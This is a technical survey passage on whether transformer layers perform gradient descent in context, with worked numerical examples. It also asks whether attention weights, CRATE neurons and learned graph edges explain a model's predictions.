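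For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0, a step size of 0.1 and the new input 3. The gradient of L at w = 0 is ½[(0 − 2) · 1 + (0 − 4) · 2] = −5, so the weight moves to 0.5 and the prediction is 1.5. The attention layer computes

| Example | Key times query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.05 gives −1.5. The new input's token therefore changes from (3, 0) to (3, −1.5). This construction stores the prediction with its sign reversed, so the network multiplies the last entry by −1 at the end and also predicts 1.5.

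The correct answer is 6, and one step of this size moves the prediction a quarter of the way there. The layer also replaces the examples' labels, 2 and 4, with 1.5 and 3, the errors that remain when w = 0.5, although w itself never appears in any token. A second identical layer then takes another gradient step and raises the prediction to 2.625.

The softmax interferes with this equivalence. For a new input of 0, it would weight both examples equally and return their average label, 3, although the correct answer is 0. Von Oswald and colleagues explain this offset with the approximation exp(z) ≈ 1 + z, whose 1 adds a constant. A second head can cancel the constant, because (1 + z) − (1 − z) = 2z. When they trained softmax layers on regression, one head fell well short of a gradient step, but two heads came close by roughly this subtraction.

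### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces the construction by training a single attention layer without softmax on a stream of random regression tasks. Each task had its own linear rule and ten examples, and each input was ten numbers. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero weights, using a step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks.

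The two methods had the same error and inferred almost the same linear rule from the examples. They also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The weights are the best evidence, because different algorithms can make the same predictions. Once corrected for scale, the trained matrices matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of matrices worked as well as using either one. The correction is harmless because doubling one matrix product and halving the other leaves the layer's output unchanged.

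*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the match by showing that, in a single layer of this kind, no weights do better than those that take one gradient step. The match also depends on the variety of training tasks. Layers trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not match gradient descent, but layers trained on a few thousand matched it almost perfectly.

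Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs in every layer. If the squared inputs sum to λ along some direction, the transformation changes this sum to λ(1 − γλ)², where γ is a trained number. With γ = 0.1, sums of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44. This makes the sums more equal, which lets gradient descent make similar progress in all directions. For the five-layer networks with different weights in each layer, the evidence for GD++ is mainly behavioural, because the simple scale correction was usually not enough to match the trained matrices to the construction. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) derives related algorithms as local optima of training, under restrictions on the weights.

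These experiments put each input and its label in the same token, whereas a language model reads them as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on separate tokens. Its error matched that of one gradient step rather than two. Before the error dropped, the first layer became sensitive to the token that follows each input, which suggests that the first layer copies each label into its input's token and the second layer takes the gradient step. The first layer needed the softmax to learn this.

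### Gradient steps on a function

A straight line is a poor model for most tasks. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, replace the weight w with a whole function f, which starts at zero. A gradient step then changes its value at every input q:

f(q) ← f(q) + r Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) k(xᵢ, q)

Here r is the step size, and k is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. If k is the dot product, the formula reduces to the linear case. If k(x, q) = exp(x · q), the formula is attention before the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. After the division, the correction at q is r times a weighted average of the remaining errors.

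The last two algorithms differ only in a normalising factor, so Cheng and colleagues call them very similar, but that factor can vary a lot. In the example with two pairs, the first correction at q = 0 is 6r without normalisation and 3r with it, while at q = 3 these become about 1,654r and 3.9r. The factor varies much less in Cheng and colleagues' experiments because their inputs have length one.

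Their results answer several separate questions:

| Question | Answer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Can a layer take this step? | Yes | The attention function is the kernel, which excludes softmax |
| Do many such layers reach the best possible prediction? | Yes, in the limit | The labels come from random functions described by the same kernel |
| Is there a stationary point of training with this form? | Yes, and softmax attention has one with a similar update | Symmetrically distributed data and a restricted value matrix |
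| Does training reach it? | In most experiments with three layers | The same restrictions on the weights |
| Is it the best solution for any depth? | Unknown | |

Training can settle at a stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, but that point may not be a minimum, and better weights may exist elsewhere. In a few of the experiments, some matrices stopped noticeably short of the predicted form. When Cheng and colleagues let the value matrix change the inputs as well, they found stationary points that combine gradient steps with input transformations, but they did not settle how to interpret that algorithm.

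Softmax attention also behaved differently from the gradient steps in the theory. When the labels were generated with the exponential kernel, unnormalised attention with the same kernel should eventually be best, but softmax attention was more accurate with three layers and six or more examples. Cheng and colleagues suspect that softmax attention follows another algorithm, which needs fewer layers but uses the examples less efficiently.

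An attention layer can learn a different algorithm from the one demonstrated in its training data. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a layer trained to imitate gradient descent on a classification problem. The layer instead learns normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient.

### Faster methods than gradient descent

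Least squares has an exact solution. In the worked example, it is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 10/5 = 2. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) observes that gradient descent performs this division implicitly, through repeated multiplication and addition. Newton's method performs it faster. It approximates 1/5 with a number m, which it updates by

m ← 2m − 5m²

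If m starts at 0.1, the estimate of w starts at 10m = 1. The table compares this estimate with gradient descent from the same starting point, with a step size of 0.2.

| Estimate of w after | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.938 |
| Newton's method | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step, while Newton's method squares the relative error. For inputs with several entries, a matrix replaces the number 5, and the same update approximates the matrix's inverse.

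Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked for this difference in a 12-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax. They trained it on regression tasks with inputs of 20 numbers and up to 40 examples, then fitted a separate output layer at each depth to obtain intermediate predictions. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed for the same progress grew exponentially with depth, reaching hundreds for some individual layers.

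The difference was clearer on poorly scaled inputs. When half of the directions had 100 times the variance of the others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on well-scaled inputs.

These results rule out one plain gradient step per layer in this network, but they do not identify the algorithm. BFGS, another fast method, also progressed at a rate similar to the layers', so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that accounts for the curvature of the error. They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method using one layer per iteration plus eight extra layers. The trained layers progress three times as fast as that construction, so they must be doing something else. GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues cite a later finding that a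 variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method. Their disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is therefore partly about which methods count as gradient descent.

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites recent proofs that, through training, one kind of linear transformer learns multi-step gradient descent and a softmax transformer with several heads learns ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the learned rule depends strongly on the training data. Results from networks trained only on regression may therefore not carry over to networks trained on text.

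### Tests on ordinary language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) makes this objection to the earlier work. It distinguishes the hypothesis that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent from the hypothesis that the weights of pretrained language models do. It tests the second hypothesis, mainly on LLaMA-7B, with three kinds of evidence.

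The first argument against the hypothesis concerns the weights. At LLaMA's size, von Oswald and colleagues' query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This is weak evidence because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors. Rotating all token vectors and adjusting the matrices to match would replace the zeros with other values without changing what the layer computes.

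Shen and colleagues also found that LLaMA's output probabilities changed when they shuffled eight examples from a news-classification task, whereas a gradient step on all examples together gives the same result in any order. Shuffling the examples in the prompt changed the output more than shuffling them for fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time.

This rules out exact full-batch gradient descent but not a close variant of it, because each example in a text-generating model can attend only to itself and earlier examples. If the second pair in the worked example is changed to (2, 3), no straight line through zero fits both pairs. Two of the constructed layers, applied with this restriction, then give a prediction for 3 of 2.145 if (1, 2) comes first and 2.160 if (2, 3) does. The layers still add up errors weighted by similarity, but the result now depends on the order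 of the examples.

In the third test, Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of LLaMA when it was given one to eight examples in the prompt with its outputs after fine-tuning on the same examples, using four text-classification datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 0.36 to 0.49, and it took 512 examples to reach 0.65 to 0.75.

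In-context learning in LLaMA is therefore not interchangeable with ordinary fine-tuning. The overlap scores are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because versions fine-tuned with different step sizes or for different lengths of time also overlapped little with one another. Even if the prompt triggered gradient steps, low overlap would be likely unless those steps matched the fine-tuning steps in size and number. The small model inside the transformer could also use parameters other than those Shen and colleagues adjusted. They could not search all the possibilities, and they call the equivalence "an open hypothesis".

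*IA2* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improves when it also aligns a model's internal activations with those produced by in-context learning. This fits Shen and colleagues' result, since the alignment would help little if fine-tuning already produced the same activations.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models prompts in which copying a nearby example leads to one answer and combining information from the whole prompt leads to another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, and most of the rest preferred the other. Copying a single example is hard to describe as fitting a model to all of them. But a model can combine information from the whole prompt without using gradient descent, so the experiment does not directly test whether attention layers take gradient steps.

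### An equivalence that holds for any weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, approach the question from the feed-forward layer. Let a be the attention output for a token without the examples, a + δ the output with them, and W the first feed-forward matrix. The layer computes W(a + δ). It would compute exactly the same thing without the examples if its matrix were

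W + Wδa'/‖a‖²

because multiplying the added matrix by a gives Wδ. With the numbers W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1, the matrix becomes 4.5, and 4.5 × 2 equals 3 × 3. Dherin and colleagues show that the added matrix is the smallest one that does this. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to all token positions, later blocks and layer normalisation, and check it on simple regression tasks.

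The equivalence is exact, but no transformer computes the new matrix, which differs for each token. It also holds for untrained networks and for prompts that contain no examples. Dherin and colleagues write the changes that occur as the prompt grows as gradient steps, each on its own loss. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way. The losses can be chosen to fit the changes, just as an energy can be chosen to fit any layer of any network. The gradient form alone is therefore no evidence that a model learns from the examples. For attention without softmax and with suitable weights, they do recover one gradient step on least squares, which again shows what a transformer can do.

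### What the two kinds of optimisation predict

Energy functions and in-context gradient descent make different claims about the same layers.

| | Energy over tokens | Gradient steps on examples |
|---|---|---|
| What falls | A number computed from all token vectors | A small model's error on the examples |
| What changes to reduce it | The token vectors | The small model's weights or function |
| Where it applies | Any input | Prompts that contain examples of a task |
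| What would refute it | The stated energy rises from one layer to the next | Predictions respond to the examples differently from the stated step |

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the label entries of the tokens hold the error, which is the part of each label that the small model does not yet explain. In the worked example, the error falls from 5 to 2.81 after one layer. The layer does not meet the condition for lowering the pair energy, however. That condition ties the value matrix to the query-key product, but this layer's value matrix uses the labels and its query-key product does not. A layer can therefore take an exact gradient step on the examples without meeting that condition, so evidence against one account is not evidence against the other.

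A researcher can test a proposed step by changing the examples. In the worked example, raising the label of (2, 4) by 1 raises the one-step prediction for 3 by 0.3 and the exact least-squares prediction by 1.2. Adding the pair (5, 10) to the prompt reduces the least-squares effect to 0.2, but the effect in the constructed layer stays at 0.3 if its output matrix is unchanged. Several gradient steps would give other values, which the researcher can also calculate in advance.

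To run this test on a language model, researchers must specify the small model, its input features, and the size and number of its gradient steps. Otherwise, they can always blame a failed comparison on the wrong choice of small model, and the hypothesis that language models learn in context by gradient descent is too vague to refute.

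## Whether attention weights and learned graphs explain a prediction

Researchers use "interpretable" for at least three kinds of knowledge: which algorithm a layer implements, what its learned parameters mean, and why a given input produced a given output. A white-box derivation identifies the algorithm, but people who study attention weights or learned graphs usually want one of the other two.

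### Three questions about one smoothing layer

Suppose three temperature sensors stand in a row, with an edge of weight 1 between neighbours. They measure 8, 0 and 0 degrees, and a layer smooths the readings with the formula x = (I + μL)⁻¹y. With μ = 1, the output is 5, 2 and 1 degrees.

Anyone who has the formula can check this result by hand. The edge weights are harder to explain when they come from learned features, as they do in the image and traffic networks.

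We can still explain why the first sensor's output is 5. The other sensors' lower readings reduce it from 8, and if we delete the edge between the first two sensors, the output returns to 8. But this does not explain why the network linked those two sensors.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers often call models interpretable without defining the word. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people produce afterwards and which may not describe the mechanism. Transparency has three levels in his scheme:

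- A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- It is algorithmically transparent if we understand its training, for instance because we can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

White-box networks meet these standards only in part. Do and colleagues' total-variation network runs about a thousand conjugate-gradient steps on each image, far too many for a person to follow. Lipton doesn't count models with "highly engineered or anonymous features" as decomposable, and this network's features have no explanation, although its calculations do. The smoothing problem inside a layer can have a unique solution, but nothing guarantees one for training the feature network.

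Yu and colleagues call a network white-box if "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", and describe CRATE as "mathematically fully interpretable". In Lipton's terms, this covers the calculations but not the learned parameters. He also warns that even a simple parameter can mislead, because the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

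### Different attention weights, same prediction

In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain predictions, mostly using types of network older than the transformer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector called a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, from which an output layer makes a prediction. Other researchers had often displayed the attention weights as a heatmap over the text to show which words were responsible for the prediction.

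Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. Another is the change in the prediction when the word is left out. The table gives the average Kendall rank correlation between attention weights and these measures. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

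| Texts | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, word left out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, negative reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace suspect the agreement is weak in BiLSTMs because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. A large weight at one word may then reflect information from other words.

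They also tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. For each text, they kept the hidden states and shuffled the weights 100 times. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction.

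Different attention weights can produce the same output when that output depends on a single number. Suppose three hidden states have values of −4, −4 and 2 before weighting, and the score is their weighted sum. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is −3.7. Swapping the first two weights leaves the score unchanged, but a heatmap would highlight the second word instead of the first.

For many texts, the alternative weights were almost as far from the originals as possible. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes. In these records a few words are decisive, and moving the weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

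### The reply: an explanation, or the explanation

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative attention weights freely for each text. A network computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention weights provide one explanation among several, so finding another does not make them meaningless.

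They ran four tests:

- They gave every word the same weight, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- They trained the same network from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights normally vary.
- They used a trained network's weights in a simpler network that sees each word without its context.
- They trained an "adversary", a complete network that learns to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible.

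On the two news datasets, equal attention weights lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. "Attention is not not Explanation" dropped those datasets, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The table gives F1 scores for the other four. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and the anaemia task is to distinguish chronic from acute cases in hospital records.

| Network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
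|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BiLSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Trained adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
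| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial models support much of Jain and Wallace's point. They score about as well as the original model, and their predictions differ from the original's by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. Yet their attention weights differ from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace found weights that differed even more by searching on each text separately, so attention weights can vary less when a single network has to produce them for every text.

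The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights that network learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The test measures how useful the weights are to another network, so the result isn't evidence that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The last row exaggerates the contrast because it uses adversaries trained with a different setting. Their weights were further from the original's (0.58 to 0.65), and the diabetes adversary's own F1 score had dropped to 0.690.

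Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They advise anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights to be cautious.

The adversary method may not work on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that two-class classifiers are especially easy to manipulate because their prediction is a single number. The failure could also mean only that the training method was unsuitable.

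### Attention weights in large language models

A large language model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights. Its later layers average vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so Jain and Wallace's worry about hidden states applies at every layer after the first. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), recent analyses have challenged the assumption that attention weights show importance or the flow of information.

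In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the assumption by changing the weights. In every head of every layer, they added a constant to the pre-softmax affinity of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers believe help a model retain context. The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. The change had no measurable effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out, and seemed to harm a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

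Changing the text itself had a clearer effect. When Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at clause boundaries, predictions over spans of 40 to 80 tokens deteriorated less. They conclude that these tokens contribute through what the model computes in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but tested for its effects at 40 to 90. It also used only two random seeds for each LLaMA model. Most importantly, it changed all heads in the same way. If a few heads matter for a given prediction, the same change could help some and disrupt others. The result is good evidence against using average attention to measure importance, but weak evidence about the weights of a particular head.

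Attention weights can still help explain a prediction when combined carefully. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score each input token by how consistently it receives the highest attention across layers. They report that the scores are about as faithful as those of more complex methods, and that the method uses 22% less graphics memory and has 30% less delay.

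### Which token a head attends to, and what it copies

Explaining an attention head means explaining both why it attends to a token and what it copies from that token. A heatmap shows only the attention weights. If a head attends to one token with weight 0.9 but the head's value and output matrices map that token's vector to nearly zero, the token adds little to the head's output, and a token with weight 0.1 can add more.

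Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trace both parts in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each token's vector as a sum of a few "features". Many features respond to something people can name, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. If token i's vector is the sum of features uₘ with strengths αₘ, and token j's is the sum of features uₙ with strengths βₙ, then the affinity between them, apart from the division by √d, is

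eᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ αₘβₙ uₘ'Q'Kuₙ

plus terms for constants and for what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each term of the sum comes from one pair of features, so the largest terms say why the affinity is high. To find out what the head copies, they multiply its attention weight by the effect that a feature of token j has, after the value and output matrices, on a feature in the next layer.

In one example, the model is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues' earlier method showed that the model had copied the name from the first "Sally". They say this is "not a useful explanation" because it doesn't reveal why the heads attended to that token. Their new analysis found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

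To check this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the calculation of the affinities for "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, and the model predicted other typical names for aunts instead. When asked for the opposite of "petit", the model normally answered "grand", but after they suppressed features for "opposite" in the queries, it began to give French synonyms of "small".

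These experiments meet a standard that heatmaps alone do not, because the researchers named a cause, changed it and observed the expected effect. However, the method explains only affinities, and a weight also depends on the affinities of all competing tokens. Other heads can also compensate for a change. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many to get the same effect. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a related approach, splitting the space of queries and keys into a few components that people can interpret.

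All this work is on models that were not derived from an optimisation problem. Explaining predictions therefore does not require a known algorithm, although having one might make it easier.

### Attention maps that outline objects

The evidence that white-box networks are easier to read comes mainly from CRATE. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) took the attention weights of the class token, an extra token from which the network predicts what is in an image, and turned them into a rough outline of the main object. They compared this outline with outlines drawn by people in the PASCAL VOC image collection. The score is the area where the two outlines overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover.

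| Model | Training | Small version | Base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | image labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| ViT | image labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| ViT | DINO (no labels) | 27.0 | 27.3 |

With the same training, CRATE's attention follows objects more closely than ViT's, although the gap shrinks from 9.8 points to 4.4 in the larger models. DINO, a training method that uses no labels, gives an ordinary ViT better object outlines than CRATE's, so readable attention maps don't require a white-box architecture.

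Yu and colleagues replaced CRATE's layers with ViT's one at a time to find out which part of CRATE is responsible. The scores for finding objects are average precision on COCO, another image collection.

| Attention layer | Feed-forward layer | Outlines (VOC) | Finding objects (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | CRATE | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| CRATE | ViT | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| ViT | CRATE | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT | ViT | 14.1 | 0.0 |

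CRATE's attention layer accounts for most of the improvement in outlines, while finding objects seems to need both layers. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the compression objective, because sharing one matrix among queries, keys and values could produce cleaner maps for reasons unrelated to it. A useful comparison would be a network that has the same sharing but isn't derived from that objective.

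Yu and colleagues also show four heads that respond to animals' legs, bodies, faces or ears. They picked these heads by eye on one image and then displayed them on others. The examples are suggestive, but they don't show how often the heads find the right part or how many heads have no clear meaning.

Even an attention map that outlined an object perfectly would not explain a classification. A network could attend to a horse and still recognise it partly by the grass, since earlier layers have mixed information between patches. To test this, one could hide the patches that the attention map highlights, hide an equal number of other patches instead, and compare how much the prediction changes in each case.

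### Neurons in CRATE language models

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma compared CRATE language models with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. They examined the feed-forward neurons, which in CRATE are the entries of a sparse code. Their CRATE models take two ISTA steps per layer and use a code with four times as many entries as the token vector.

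To score a neuron, one language model reads text excerpts with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. A second model receives only the explanation and the text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The table gives average scores, apparently multiplied by 100, for three ways of choosing the excerpts.

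| Layers | Random excerpts, CRATE | Random excerpts, GPT-2 | Top and random, CRATE | Top and random, GPT-2 | Short excerpts, CRATE | Short excerpts, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

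The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 103% over GPT-2, from 3.14 to 6.36 with six layers, although the relative gains with two and three layers are larger. If these scores are correlations multiplied by 100, the average explanation predicts a neuron's activity very poorly in both models, with correlations of about 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.06 for the other model. GPT-2 scores higher with one layer, and with 12 layers the two models score about the same except on random excerpts.

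Bai and Ma also trained sparse autoencoders on the smaller models, to see whether analysing an ordinary model after training would work as well. On short excerpts, the autoencoder raised GPT-2's score by 38.1 points and CRATE's by 34.8. Without autoencoders, CRATE's advantage over GPT-2 on that measure was at most about 2 points. On longer excerpts, CRATE alone scored higher than GPT-2 with an autoencoder, and adding an autoencoder to CRATE lowered its score by 10.2 points.

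CRATE predicts the next token somewhat less well than GPT-2. Bai and Ma concluded that this probably doesn't explain its higher interpretability scores, because an earlier, less accurate checkpoint of CRATE was also less interpretable. Size doesn't explain them either, since the 12-layer CRATE, with 81.2 million parameters, scores higher on all three measures than the 6-layer GPT-2, with 81.1 million.

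Bai and Ma did not compare CRATE with a GPT-2 trained to keep most of its neurons inactive. CRATE's sparsity penalty encourages inactivity, and a neuron that is inactive on unrelated text is easier to describe. The gain on random excerpts may therefore come from sparsity, whether or not the layers compress anything. The scores also concern what neurons mean, which is only one step towards explaining a prediction. In a few examples, Bai and Ma activated a neuron by hand and saw the probabilities of related words rise, which is closer to a causal test.

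### Which objections apply to learned graphs

Jain and Wallace's finding that different weights can give the same output applies to graphs too. Suppose a missing pixel has three neighbours with values of 10, 15 and 20. A graph that links it only to the neighbour with value 15 gives 15, and so does a graph that links it equally to the neighbours with values 10 and 20. The image networks have many more edge weights than output values, so many graphs could produce the same image.

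Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies here, so an alternative graph is a serious rival only if a feature network could learn to produce it for all images. Nobody knows how much the graph could vary under that condition. Training the same network from several random starting points and comparing the graphs would be an easy first check.

The objection about hidden states is weaker for graph networks. An attention weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the value vector contains, but smoothing networks have no value matrix, and their nodes hold measurements such as brightness or traffic speed. An edge with positive weight pulls the values at its two nodes together by a calculable amount.

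This advantage is greatest in the first block. Later blocks receive values that already depend on many nodes, so an edge there may pass on information from distant nodes. Cai and colleagues' network mixes nearby pixels even before the first graph step.

### Predicting what happens when an edge changes

For the smoothing layer x = (I + μL)⁻¹y, there is an exact formula for the effect of an edge. Let g be the layer's output for a signal that is 1 at node i, −1 at node j and 0 everywhere else. If the weight of the edge between i and j changes by δ, the output changes by

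−μδ(xᵢ − xⱼ) g / (1 + μδ(gᵢ − gⱼ))

The table applies this to the three sensors.

| Graph | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both edges | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Without the edge between 1 and 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the edge between 2 and 3 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 |

Both edges have weight 1, but deleting the first changes sensor 1 by 3 degrees and deleting the second changes it by a third of a degree. An edge between two nodes with equal outputs has no effect, however large its weight, because xᵢ − xⱼ is zero. The edges with the largest weights are therefore not necessarily the most important ones.

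With total variation, by contrast, a test that makes only small changes to an edge weight can wrongly suggest that the edge doesn't matter. In the earlier example, the missing pixel had neighbours with values of 10 and 20, the edge weights were 0.779 and 0.105, and the pixel's value was 10. Lowering the larger weight to 0.2 leaves the value at 10, but deleting that edge changes it to 20.

To test a trained network, a researcher would pick an edge, predict the effect of changing it, run the altered network and compare. The prediction must not come from running the altered network itself, since it would then always be correct. Three comparisons would be informative:

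| Prediction based on | Compare with | If they agree |
|---|---|---|
| The exact solution of the stated problem | Output of the trained solver | The solver still behaves like the algorithm |
| The effect within one block | Final output, with all later graphs recomputed | That block's graph accounts for the result |
| The size of the edge weight | Measured effect of deleting the edge | Strong edges are the important ones |

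The trained solver could fail the first comparison because of its learned coefficients and fixed number of steps. A changed edge's effect within one block could be a poor guide to its effect on the final output, because the change alters the image from which later feature networks compute their graphs. Freezing those later graphs in a second run would separate the edge's direct effect from its effect through them, much as Kamath and colleagues froze the other attention heads.

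The researcher also has to decide whether to change a weight before or after normalisation. If a node has normalised weights of 0.88 and 0.12, removing the larger edge before normalisation raises the smaller weight to 1. Both weights then change, but the formula above covers a change to a single edge, so the researcher would have to apply it to each in turn, updating x and g each time.

Qi and colleagues identified congestion hubs in their traffic network without altering any edges. A fair test would alter strong edges, random edges and edges with a large predicted effect, across many inputs. If predicted and measured changes agreed closely for all three groups, the graph would explain how the network combines its measurements. Nobody has established this for attention weights in general.

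Such a test would still not explain why the network connected two nodes. The squared distance between the nodes' features is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector of the matrix M, so a researcher can see which combination of features separates the two nodes. To learn what that combination represents, the researcher could change its value at one node, check that the edge weight changes as the formula predicts, and then look for what inputs with similar values have in common.
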